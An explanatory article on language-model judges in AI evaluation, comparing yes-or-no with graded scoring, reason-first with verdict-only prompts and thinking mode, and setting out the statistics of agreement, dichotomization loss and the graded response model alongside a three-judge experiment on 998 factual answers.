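# Yes-or-no versus graded scoring by language-model judges, and what happens when the judge may not reason first

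## How a language model grades an open-ended answer

In AI evaluation, language models now do most of the grading of free-text answers. A developer sends a second model a prompt containing the question, the system's answer and some grading instructions. Researchers call this second model the judge, and the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Whoever writes the grading prompt makes two choices. The first is the scale, which can be binary, such as yes or no, or graded, with three or more ordered values, such as 0 to 5. The second is whether the judge may reason in writing before grading. The two choices are independent, and most experiments vary only one.

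### Why string matching fails

A multiple-choice test needs no judge because a program can compare letters, but free text is harder to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. In ordinary language, however, the set contains every paraphrase of a correct answer, and nobody can list them all.

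Suppose a system is asked "Who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Physics, and for what?" and answers "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar". The reference answer, a known correct answer kept for comparison, might be "Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor, for discovering a new type of pulsar". (A pulsar is a collapsed star that sends out regular radio pulses.) The system's answer is partly correct because it names Hulse and gets the discovery roughly right, but it omits Taylor.

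Exact match, the traditional test, rejects this answer because the strings differ. It also rejects "Hulse and Taylor, who found the first binary pulsar", which is correct. The usual softer alternative, the F1 score, gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of words in common, divided by the total number of words in both texts, after the program strips capitals, punctuation and articles. The correct paraphrase scores 0.42 and the answer without Taylor scores 0.63. The highest of the three scores, 0.91, goes to "Joseph Taylor and Russell Hulse, for discovering a new type of quasar", which is wrong about the discovery.

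In practice, exact match rejected many correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people regrade the answers of twelve systems to 301 factual questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model answering without examples, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human grading. Exact match rejected "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing because the answer list had only "Peking". It underrated long answers the most, since a full sentence containing the right date doesn't match the date alone. Regrading also changed the ranking of the systems.

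Kamalloo and colleagues also tried InstructGPT as a judge, with a four-line prompt that gave the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then asked whether the candidate was correct. Its ranking of the systems came much closer to the human ranking than exact match did, but it introduced a different, smaller error by being too generous to long, confident answers. Of 47 wrong answers that contained unsupported claims, InstructGPT accepted 30, while the newer GPT-4 accepted 9 with the same prompt.

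Some evaluations still combine exact match with a language-model judge. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) runs exact match first and calls the judge only for answers that fail it.

### What the judge receives

Every judge needs the question and the answer being graded, but a reference answer is optional. A judge that has one only needs to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, while a judge without one must know or work out the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics problems, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller, scored 0.97 with it. On general knowledge and science questions, more than 80% of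 the errors leading judges made without a reference were answers they accepted but people had marked wrong. These results cover questions with a single correct answer, which essay questions don't have.

For longer answers, a grader may instead supply a rubric, a list of requirements called criteria that are checked separately. A rubric for the Nobel question could have three criteria: the answer names Hulse, names Taylor, and identifies the discovery as a pulsar. The judge returns a verdict on each, and a program adds them up.

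All of this is pointwise grading, in which the judge grades one answer by itself. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A pairwise judge might prefer the Hulse answer to one that credits Albert Einstein, but that wouldn't show whether the Hulse answer deserves a pass. The choice between yes-or-no and graded scoring arises mainly in pointwise grading.

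### Four prompts for one answer

The four illustrative prompts below differ only in their closing instruction. Each begins with the Nobel question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar". The outputs are invented to show their form, and a real judge could return other grades.

| Design | Closing instruction | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, verdict-only | Is the answer correct? Reply "yes" or "no" and nothing else. | No |
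| Binary, reason-first | Is the answer correct? Explain in one or two sentences, then write "yes" or "no". | The answer names Hulse and the pulsar but omits Taylor, and the question asks who shared the prize. No |
| 0 to 5, verdict-only | How correct is the answer, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (fully)? Reply with the number and nothing else. | 3 |
| 0 to 5, reason-first | How correct is the answer, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (fully)? Explain in one or two sentences, then write the number. | One of two laureates is missing. The discovery is right, though vague. 3 |

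A verdict-only prompt forbids any explanation, while a reason-first prompt requires one before the grade. The prompts in the first and third rows differ only in scale, and those in the first and second differ only in whether the judge reasons before grading. Someone who replaces the first prompt with the fourth changes both, so they cannot tell which change affected the grades.

None of the four prompts specifies how heavily to penalize an answer for leaving out Taylor. A "yes" is defensible under the first prompt if "correct" means "contains nothing false", and a 2 is defensible under the third. Evaluators who care about omissions include a rule for them in the instruction. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, the judge gives a one-word verdict and must reject any answer that omits required information.

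Both verdict-only designs are in use. The judge prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) requires a single number within a stated range and forbids explanations and extra text.

### Why the order of grade and explanation matters

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes each token from the prompt and from the tokens it has already written, and it does not go back to revise them. (Strictly, it computes a probability for every possible next token and then selects one, so a judge's output also contains score probabilities.)

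Under the verdict-only prompt, the model writes the grade first, so it must do any comparison of names within the computation that produces that one token. That may be enough for an easy comparison. Under the reason-first prompt, the model has already written "omits Taylor" when it computes the grade, so those words can affect the result. Written reasoning can also mislead the model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that with a weaker judge, an inaccurate critique may anchor the verdict.

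In a third arrangement, the score-first prompt, the judge gives the grade and then explains it. The grade cannot depend on an explanation that the model has not yet written, though the result looks like a reasoned grade. The model writes the explanation to fit the grade. The instruction to explain can still affect the grade because it is already in the prompt, so score-first and verdict-only grades may differ.

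Writing out reasons can improve a grade only if the judge writes them before the grade, which is easy to miss when writing a prompt. *BoRP* (2026) contains a score-first prompt whose numbered steps tell the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale", but the required output format puts the score first. Unless the model reasons out of sight before answering, it has no rationale on which to base the score. The same limit applies to the claim in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) that providing an explanation makes the result more accurate and closer to human judgement.

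### Thinking mode

Many current models reason before their visible output when a setting called thinking mode is on, whatever the prompt says about explanations. In this mode, a judge given the first prompt in the table might reason for several hundred tokens about whether omitting Taylor is fatal and then output "No". The evaluator's log would show only that word. For studying how reasoning affects grades, this "No" is closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

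The instruction "Do not explain" limits only the visible reply, which comes after the thinking. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that the newest Claude models return the thinking text empty by default, though the models still think and customers still pay for it. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens and bills for them.

Asking the model not to think is unreliable too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that the same kind of instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Thinking counts towards the limit on output length, so a grading script that leaves room for only a one-word verdict may get back no verdict.

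The most dependable way to turn thinking off is through the developer's setting, but several leading models don't have one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject a request to disable thinking, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none", and Google's *Thinking* lists Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as models on which users cannot turn it off. Some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, still let users disable it. A model that adapts its thinking to the difficulty of the request may also skip it on easy items, so one batch of verdict-only grades can mix answers that the judge reasoned about with answers that it did not. OpenAI and Google return a count of reasoning tokens with each response, which shows whether the judge reasoned about that answer.

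An experiment on judges that are not allowed to reason therefore has to report whether thinking mode was on, as well as the prompt. *MemLens* (2026) does so for its binary judge, a Qwen model with thinking disabled. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran all six of their judges in non-thinking mode with a prompt that called for a single number.

### Measuring how good a judge is

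Researchers usually test a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often the judge gives the same grade. The raw agreement rate can make a poor judge look good. If people mark 90 of 100 answers correct, a judge that outputs "yes" every time agrees with them 90% of the time without assessing the answers.

Chance-corrected agreement deals with this. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance given how often each says "yes", and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

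kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The judge that always outputs "yes" has observed agreement of 0.9 and chance agreement of 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. The two human graders in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, which is 86.4% raw agreement, and their kappa was 0.73. (That study used Fleiss's kappa, and Chandak and colleagues used Scott's pi; both are variants that estimate chance agreement slightly differently.) These graders had a search engine and were grading short factual answers, yet their kappa was still well below 1, and it makes little sense to expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

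Graded scores need other measures, because a judge that gives 3 where a person gives 4 is nearly right. Correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. It doesn't measure how harsh a judge is. If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though the judge is two points too low every time.

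The intraclass correlation, in the absolute-agreement form that Li and colleagues use, detects this. It is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between the answers, where the total also includes random disagreement and any steady gap in harshness between graders. In the example it is 0.45, and it would be 0.77 if the judge were only one point too low. Which measure matters depends on how the scores are used. Uniform harshness does no harm when one judge is used to rank systems, but it does when there is a pass mark or when someone compares scores from two judges.

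Consistency, a separate property, is how far a judge gives the same grade when the run, the wording of the prompt or the order of answers changes. Measuring it requires no human grades. A judge that passes any answer containing the names Hulse and Taylor would output "yes" every time it graded "Hulse and Taylor, for discovering a quasar", so it would be perfectly consistent across runs but always wrong about that answer. Another judge might give the answer that omits Taylor a 2 on some runs and a 3 on others, where a person would give 3, and still be more useful than the first.

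Zhang and colleagues measured the consistency and accuracy of binary verdicts on medical and scientific answers. They repeated each judgement five times to measure consistency, and compared verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models to measure accuracy. Verdict-only prompts gave the most consistent verdicts, while score-first prompts gave the most accurate ones in five of eight settings. Agreement among several judges also does not guarantee agreement with people. The six judges that Li and colleagues tested formed a highly reliable panel when pooled across tasks, but the panel's average agreed less well with the average of twelve human graders. Adding more judges of the same kind would not remove an error that they all share.

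## What a single yes or no discards in theory

A system asked to name the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo discovered may get anywhere from none to all four right. Correctness here has five degrees, and a judge that replies only "yes" or "no" must divide them at some point. Measurement theory treats binary verdicts in general this way. It assumes that each answer has an underlying degree of correctness, and that answers at or above a threshold get a "yes" and the rest get a "no". The same reasoning applies to an essay, even though its degrees of correctness can't be counted.

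### Two systems whose ranking depends on the threshold

Suppose system A always names three of the four moons, while system B names all four on half of its attempts and none on the rest. The table shows how both systems score under a yes-or-no grade at every possible threshold, and under a graded score equal to the share of moons named.

| Grading rule | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
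| Pass with at least one moon | 100% | 50% | A |
| Pass with at least two | 100% | 50% | A |
| Pass with at least three | 100% | 50% | A |
| Pass only with all four | 0% | 50% | B |
| Graded score | 75% | 50% | A |

Each system's graded score is the average of its four pass rates. This holds for any set of answers, because an answer clears one of the four thresholds for each moon it receives. A binary evaluation reports only one of the four pass rates.

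B is the better system for someone who needs the whole list, since A never supplies it, while A is better for someone who can easily look up one missing moon. The instruction "Is the answer correct?" doesn't specify which of these people the evaluation is meant to serve, so that depends on the judge's threshold, which the evaluator may not know.

An unstated threshold can also make accurate judges look unreliable. Suppose two judges both count moons without error and grade equal numbers of answers from A and B, but one requires all four moons for a pass and the other requires two. They disagree about every answer from A and agree about every answer from B, so their raw agreement is 50%. The strict judge passes 25% of all answers and the lenient one 75%, which makes chance agreement 37.5% and kappa only 0.2. An evaluator might well conclude that one judge was poor at recognizing moons, but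 stating the pass mark in the prompt would have raised kappa to 1.

A graded average discards information too. A third system that names all four moons three-quarters of the time and none otherwise scores 75%, the same as A, though it behaves much more like B. The average also gives every part equal weight, which suits a list of moons better than the steps of a proof. Keeping each answer's grade solves the first problem, because the evaluator can then calculate the pass rate at any threshold. An evaluator who keeps only the yes-or-no scores cannot recover the grades.

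### The cost in extra answers

Psychologists have argued about this loss for decades, because they often divide people into high and low groups on scales of anxiety or self-esteem. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates it with four people spread along a scale. The same loss occurs when a judge applies a pass mark of 50 to four answers that deserve 10, 48, 52 and 90 out of 100. The answers worth 48 and 52 get opposite verdicts although they are nearly equal, while the answer worth 48 gets the same verdict as the one worth 10.

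The size of the loss depends on how quality is distributed. The standard calculation assumes a normal distribution, the bell curve. Let X be the quality of an answer, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let D be the verdict, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Write p for the share of answers that pass and h for the height of the bell curve at the threshold. The covariance of X and D, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, works out as exactly h. The standard deviation of D is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between quality and verdict:

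correlation of X and D = h / √(p(1 − p))

For a threshold at the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation is 0.798, which is the square root of 2/π. The verdicts' correlation with anything else linearly related to quality, such as human grades, shrinks by the same factor. If graded scores correlate 0.50 with human grades, verdicts split at the median would correlate about 0.40 with them.

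The number of answers needed to detect a weak relationship grows with one over the square of the correlation. One over 0.798 squared is π/2, or about 1.57, so an evaluator needs 57% more answers to make up for the cut. *Two Issues Concerning the Analysis of Grouped Data* (Selvin, 1986) reaches the same figure for a comparison of two groups, which is closer to an evaluator's comparison of two systems. Its example is blood pressure, recorded either as a measurement or as "hypertensive" or "not hypertensive". When the groups differ only modestly, classifying 157 people gives the same power to detect the difference as measuring 100.

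Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) shows how splitting scores into two groups increases the number of cases a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual significance level, a researcher needs 84 cases with the original scores and 133 if the scores are split at the average. Splitting them anywhere else requires even more cases. In the table below, the multipliers in the first three rows come from Cohen, and the rest come from the formula.

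| Share of answers that pass | Correlations shrink to | Answers needed, relative to graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 of their value | 1.6 times |
| 69% or 31% | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| 84% or 16% | 0.66 | 2.3 times |
| 90% or 10% | 0.58 | 2.9 times |
| 95% or 5% | 0.47 | 4.5 times |

Moving the pass mark moderately away from the median loses little extra information, and the loss becomes steep only once nearly everything passes or nearly everything fails. A lenient yes-or-no judge on an easy test therefore compares strong systems poorly, even if each of its verdicts is defensible.

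These figures assume a bell curve, which real answers don't follow exactly. Cohen estimated that the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher with real data, so the loss would be smaller but still substantial. The calculation also favors the graded score by assuming that the judge can report finer degrees accurately.

The loss is larger still when the human grades are binary as well, as they often are in tests of judges. Cohen assumed that cutting both variables simply applies the multiplier twice. MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong and give the correct relation for two cuts at the average:

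correlation after both cuts = (2/π) × arcsin(original correlation)

Suppose a judge and a person assess quality on fine scales and their assessments correlate 0.90. If both report only pass or fail, and each passes half of the answers, the correlation falls to 0.71. When two graders have the same pass rate, the correlation between their pass-or-fail verdicts equals kappa. A kappa of 0.71 for a binary judge and a correlation of 0.90 for a graded one can therefore reflect the same underlying agreement, so the difference between the two numbers is not evidence that the graded judge is better.

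Small samples can also hide the loss or reverse it. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples at each of several sizes and counted how often splitting a variable at the median raised its correlation with another variable. When the true correlation was 0.50, this happened in about 10% of samples of 50 cases and about 1% of samples of 150. When it was 0.30, this happened in 24% of samples of 50. So if a binary judge agrees with people better than a graded one does on 50 test answers, the result may well be due to chance.

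### How much a few more categories recover

A scale needs only a few points to avoid most of this loss. Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for normally distributed quantities. Engineers faced the same problem when converting continuous signals to digital form. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, computed the best category boundaries for a normally distributed signal and the average squared error that remains after replacing each value with its category's mean.

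Subtracting that error from the signal's total variance gives the share of information kept. For two categories, the share is 64%, the square of 0.798, so the engineering result matches the statistical one.

| Categories | Information kept | Share of answers in each category, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50, 50 |
| 3 | 81% | 27, 46, 27 |
| 4 | 88% | 16, 34, 34, 16 |
| 5 | 92% | 11, 24, 30, 24, 11 |
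| 7 | 96% | |
| 10 | 98% | |

Adding a third category, "partly correct", between "correct" and "incorrect" helps the most, recovering almost half of what the binary verdict lost. Going from five categories to ten adds only about six percentage points.

The percentages are upper limits, because they assume the best possible boundaries. A five-point judge keeps 92% of the information only if it spreads its grades roughly as the last column shows. One that gives most answers a 4 keeps much less. A judge may also leave part of its scale unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two judges on a five-point scale, one that returns all five scores and one that returns only 3, 4 and 5. The second is in effect using a three-point scale, so it can keep at most 81% on a normal distribution.

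### The graded response model

So far the threshold has been a sharp line, with every answer above it passing. Real judges are less regular, and an answer near the line may pass on one run and fail on the next. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969 for ordered grades, replaces the sharp line with a probability. Choi and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in this form:

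P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β<sub>k</sub>)))

- Y is the grade that the judge gives, and k is one of the possible grades, so the left-hand side is the probability of a grade of k or higher.
- θ (theta) is the underlying quality of the answer. Nobody observes it directly, and the analyst estimates it from the grades.
- β<sub>k</sub> (beta) is the threshold for grade k, on the same scale as θ. An answer whose quality equals β<sub>k</sub> has a 50% chance of getting at least k.
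- α (alpha) is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability rises around a threshold. With a very large α the model returns to the sharp line, and with α near 0 the grade hardly depends on quality.
- exp is the exponential function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A five-point scale has four thresholds, each higher than the one before. The lowest grade needs no threshold because every answer gets at least that grade.

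As an example, a judge might have α = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for grades 2, 3, 4 and 5. For an answer of quality 0.7, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least a 2, 92% of at least a 3, 60% of at least a 4, and 17% of a 5. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the chance of each exact grade. The most likely grade is a 4, at 43%, followed by a 3, at 32%. The average over many runs would be about 3.7.

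With two categories only one threshold is left, and the formula becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

This judge would pass the same answer 60% of the time if its single threshold were at 0.5, and 99% of the time if the threshold were at −1.5. The answer's quality is 0.7 in both cases, which is one reason the probability of a "yes" differs from the degree of correctness.

In the theory behind the model, one binary verdict adds α² × P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)) to the precision of the estimate of θ. This amount is largest at the threshold, where P(yes) is one half. It falls to 19% of that maximum for an answer that passes 95% of the time, and to 4% for one that passes 99% of the time. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from a verdict on a borderline answer, but little about which of two clearly good answers is better. With extra thresholds, a graded judge can separate answers in several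 regions.

A pass rate alone does not show whether the answers are good or the threshold is low. Adding the same amount to θ and β leaves every probability unchanged, so a rise in the pass rate after a change of prompt could come from better answers or a lower threshold. Choi and colleagues address this by giving each judge the same answers under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their analysis assigns each answer a single θ across all four versions and lets α and the thresholds vary between versions, so any shift in harshness appears in the thresholds. An evaluator who changes the judge and the test answers at the same time cannot make this check.

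### When a binary verdict loses little

These losses matter only if the finer degrees do, and for some answers they don't. Suppose a system gives the right drug and the right time of day, but ten times the right dose. Counting parts would give it two-thirds of the marks, far too many for an answer that could kill the patient. The useful distinction is between answers that are entirely right and all others, and a verdict that draws the line there discards nothing of value. If only a complete answer is of any use, system B is better than system A, but average partial credit ranks them in the wrong order.

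The critics of splitting allow narrow exceptions of this kind. MacCallum and colleagues accept a split when statistical tests support two distinct groups with a clear dividing point between them. They also accept one when many cases pile up at an extreme, as when many people in a survey of cigarettes smoked per day report zero. Even then, they note, the split throws away the differences among smokers. The abstract of *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) similarly limits the practice to highly skewed variables and to relations that don't follow a straight line. Cohen was stricter and recommended fitting a curve to the full scores where the relation bends. For the drug answer, that would mean keeping the part-by-part grades and giving no credit unless the dose is right.

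This exception holds only if the threshold is well placed. If a judge overlooks the wrong dose because most of the answer is right, its threshold is misplaced, and reporting only "yes" makes the mistake harder to spot.

Binary verdicts also do better when an evaluator has many questions and cares only about averages. If two systems' answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the second system is better by 0.2 on average, a threshold at the first system's average gives pass rates of 50% and 58%. With 100 questions per system, the gap between pass rates is 1.1 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), compared with 1.4 times for graded scores. Binary verdicts also reach 1.4 with 157 questions per system. If extra questions are easy to obtain, using them may be worthwhile for the sake of a simpler prompt.

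Asking more questions reduces only the random part of the loss. In the moon example, system A scores 0% under the strict rule no matter how many questions it is asked. If the questions varied in difficulty, so that A sometimes named all four items and sometimes two, its pass rate would begin to reflect its quality. School tests work this way: right-or-wrong questions of varying difficulty add up to a finely graded total. A rubric of binary criteria has the same effect within a single answer, at least when the parts are easy to separate. Four yes-or-no checks, one per moon, restore the scores of 75% for A and 50% for B.

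Splitting a noisy score into yes or no keeps the noise and adds rounding error. This counts against another defence of binary grading, that a judge may be able to tell good answers from bad ones but not reliably tell a 6 from a 7, which would make the finer grades mostly accidental. MacCallum and colleagues often heard this argument from other researchers about human scales, and they reject it. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, the original scores had a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of their variation came from real differences. After a split at the median, reliability fell to 0.51. Two other ways of defining the true score gave 0.50 and 0.60.

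That reply works less well for language-model judges. MacCallum and colleagues started with graded scores and reduced them to two categories, whereas an evaluator who asks a judge for a yes or a no never collects graded scores. The two prompts set the model different tasks, and the yes-or-no task may be less noisy. If quality is normally distributed, a binary judge that makes no errors and draws its line at the median correlates 0.798 with true quality. A graded judge falls to that level when the standard deviation of its noise is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of quality. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the binary judge also makes errors, the graded judge would have to be even noisier for the two to be equally accurate. Only measuring how reliable judges are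 on each scale can show whether graded scoring is that much noisier.

Noise does limit the value of very fine scales. Rounding to categories of width w adds an error with a variance of roughly w²/12. Suppose the error in a judge's scores on a 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 10 points before rounding. Rounding to the nearest 25, which leaves five categories, raises the total error to 12.3 points. Rounding to the nearest 10 raises it only to 10.4, and rounding to whole points leaves it at 10.0. The ninety extra categories therefore reduce the error by less than half a point. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) warns that offering people more options than they can tell apart may introduce new measurement error, and recommends between four and seven.

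### What research on human raters found

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, studied the question with 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester. Each person chose a shop or restaurant they knew and rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness. They rated each aspect on eleven scales in random order, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

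| Measure | 2 points | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating of the place | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| How well the scale let people express their feelings, out of 100 | 18 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 79 |

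The shortest scales did worst on every measure in the table, and the gains levelled off at around seven points. Repeat ratings were significantly less consistent on the 2-point scale than on scales of 6 to 10 points. They were also significantly less consistent on the 101-point scale than on the 8- and 9-point scales, which fits the warning about too many options. Differences in the correlation with the overall rating were not statistically significant. Preston and Colman generally preferred scales of 7, 9 or 10 points, but suggested that five or even three might suit people under time pressure, who found short scales quicker to use.

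The losses in this study are much smaller than the formula for a median split predicts. The 2-point scale's correlation with the overall rating is 93% of the 101-point scale's, compared with 80% under the formula. Averaging explains at least part of the gap, because Preston and Colman combined each person's five ratings before computing that correlation, and five binary ratings add up to a 6-point scale. They also correlated single ratings with the combined ratings of the same aspect on all the scales. That correlation was 0.87 for the 2-point scale and about 0.96 for scales of six or more points, a loss of about 10%. Even this probably understates the loss, because the combined rating included the 2-point rating itself.

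Earlier research on people was divided over how many categories a scale needs, as Preston and Colman's review shows. Matell and Jacoby compared scales of 2 to 19 points in 1971 and concluded that two categories could be enough, while Garner argued in 1960 for more than 20. In a 1985 computer simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, agreement between raters rose up to seven categories and then hardly changed, even with 100. Most of the evidence supports using more than three or four categories, but little supports using more than about ten.

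It is less clear that the upper limit applies to language models. One popular explanation for the limit, proposed by the psychologist George Miller in 1956, is that people can tell apart only about seven levels of a single quality. That claim concerns human perception and memory, and a judge model may have a different limit or use its scale differently. Li and colleagues cite the research on people as a reason to expect the scale to matter for judges. In their experiment, judges agreed best with people on a 0-to-5 scale and worst on 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. The number of categories cannot explain that order, because all three scales allowed fractional scores.

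## Experiments that change only the grading scale

According to measurement theory, graded scores are better than yes-or-no verdicts unless the judge's grades are much noisier. An experimenter can check this by having one model score the same answers with a yes-or-no prompt and with a graded prompt, then comparing both sets of scores with human labels. Such experiments are rarer than comparisons of different numeric scales, which show how sensitive judges are to the scale but don't include a yes-or-no condition.

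### Three judges on the same 998 answers

The most direct comparison comes from Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They took 998 answers from EVOUNA, a public dataset of five systems' answers to short factual questions. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded the answers under three prompts, all of which included the dataset's list of reference answers. The binary judge returned 0 or 1. The five-point judge chose among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with a description of each level, and the 0-to-1 judge could return any number in that range. Each judge graded every answer twice, and the experimenters averaged the two scores.

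Two people then labelled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references, and a third person settled their disagreements. They judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect, and could not classify the other 16. Feng and colleagues had chosen the 400 to include many contested answers, so they weighted the results to represent all 998.

They measured accuracy in two ways. Balanced error is the mean of the strict error (how far the scores of correct answers fall short of 1 on average) and the lenient error (the average score of incorrect answers), so it does not depend on how many answers in the sample are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half.

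Four invented answers show how the measures can diverge.

| Human label | Graded score | Yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0.75 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The graded judge has a strict error of 0.125 and a lenient error of 0.25, for a balanced error of 0.19. The yes-or-no judge has a strict error of 0.5 and no lenient error, for a balanced error of 0.25. The graded judge scores both correct answers above both incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 1. The yes-or-no judge gives the second correct answer the same score as the two incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 0.75. For a judge that returns only 0 and 1, AUROC equals 1 minus the balanced error.

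The real results were as follows.

| Judge | Balanced error | Strict error | Lenient error | AUROC | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.112 | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.894 | 0.018 |
| Five-point | 0.116 | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.930 | 0.021 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.921 | 0.016 |

The three judges have nearly the same balanced error, but they err in different directions. The binary judge in effect rejected about 20 of every 100 correct answers and accepted about 3 of every 100 wrong ones. The five-point judge gave correct answers an average score of 0.84 and wrong answers 0.07. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid crediting wrong answers would prefer the binary judge here.

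The graded judges ranked answers better. The five-point judge reached an AUROC of 0.930, while a yes-or-no judge with the same balanced error would have an AUROC of 0.884. The five-point judge's intermediate grades therefore tended to place correct answers above incorrect ones.

Both patterns held when Feng and colleagues gave the judges a short note of facts retrieved from Wikipedia as well as the references. Balanced errors fell but were still almost equal, at 0.095 to 0.097. AUROC was 0.909 for the binary judge, 0.963 for the five-point judge and 0.954 for the 0-to-1 judge. The similarity in balanced error is not peculiar to DeepSeek, since a different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had balanced errors of 0.050 to 0.051 on the 285 labelled answers that all the graders scored.

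Many of the strict errors come from the references, not the scale. For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the reference list has only Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken, so the binary judge gave "Columbus" a 0. The experimenters estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct.

The human labels also limit what the experiment can show about partly correct answers. Annotators could mark an answer only correct or incorrect, and their guidelines required them to mark it incorrect if it lacked a required part. If a person marks "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar" incorrect because it omits Taylor, a judge that gives it 0.5 has a lenient error of 0.5, even if the evaluator wants to give half credit. The binary judge was prompted to give partly correct answers 0, which matches the labels. So some of the graded judges' extra leniency may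 be intended partial credit, and they could have done better in a test with graded human labels.

All three judges had thinking mode on, so they could reason before choosing a score, even though the short reason they returned came after it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the scale only for judges that may reason first. The prompts also differed slightly in ways other than the scale. The binary and five-point prompts share most of their wording, but the 0-to-1 prompt adds detailed rules about partial credit, so comparing the binary and five-point judges better isolates the effect of the scale.

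### Unstable middle grades and a form to replace them

The last column of the results gives little evidence that yes-or-no verdicts are steadier between runs. The binary judge's average difference between runs was 0.018, which means it reversed its verdict on about 1.8% of answers. The average difference was slightly smaller for the 0-to-1 judge and slightly larger for the five-point judge.

Feng and colleagues did find intermediate categories hard to repeat in earlier tests. They ran four other graders twice on up to 427 answers and checked how often each output from the first run recurred for the same answer in the second. The least repeatable outputs included "cannot judge" and in-between descriptions such as "partial" (the answer gives only some of the items asked for) and "coarser" (the answer is less precise than the reference, such as a year where the question asks for a date). Decisions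 between correct and incorrect, or between answering and not answering, were far more stable.

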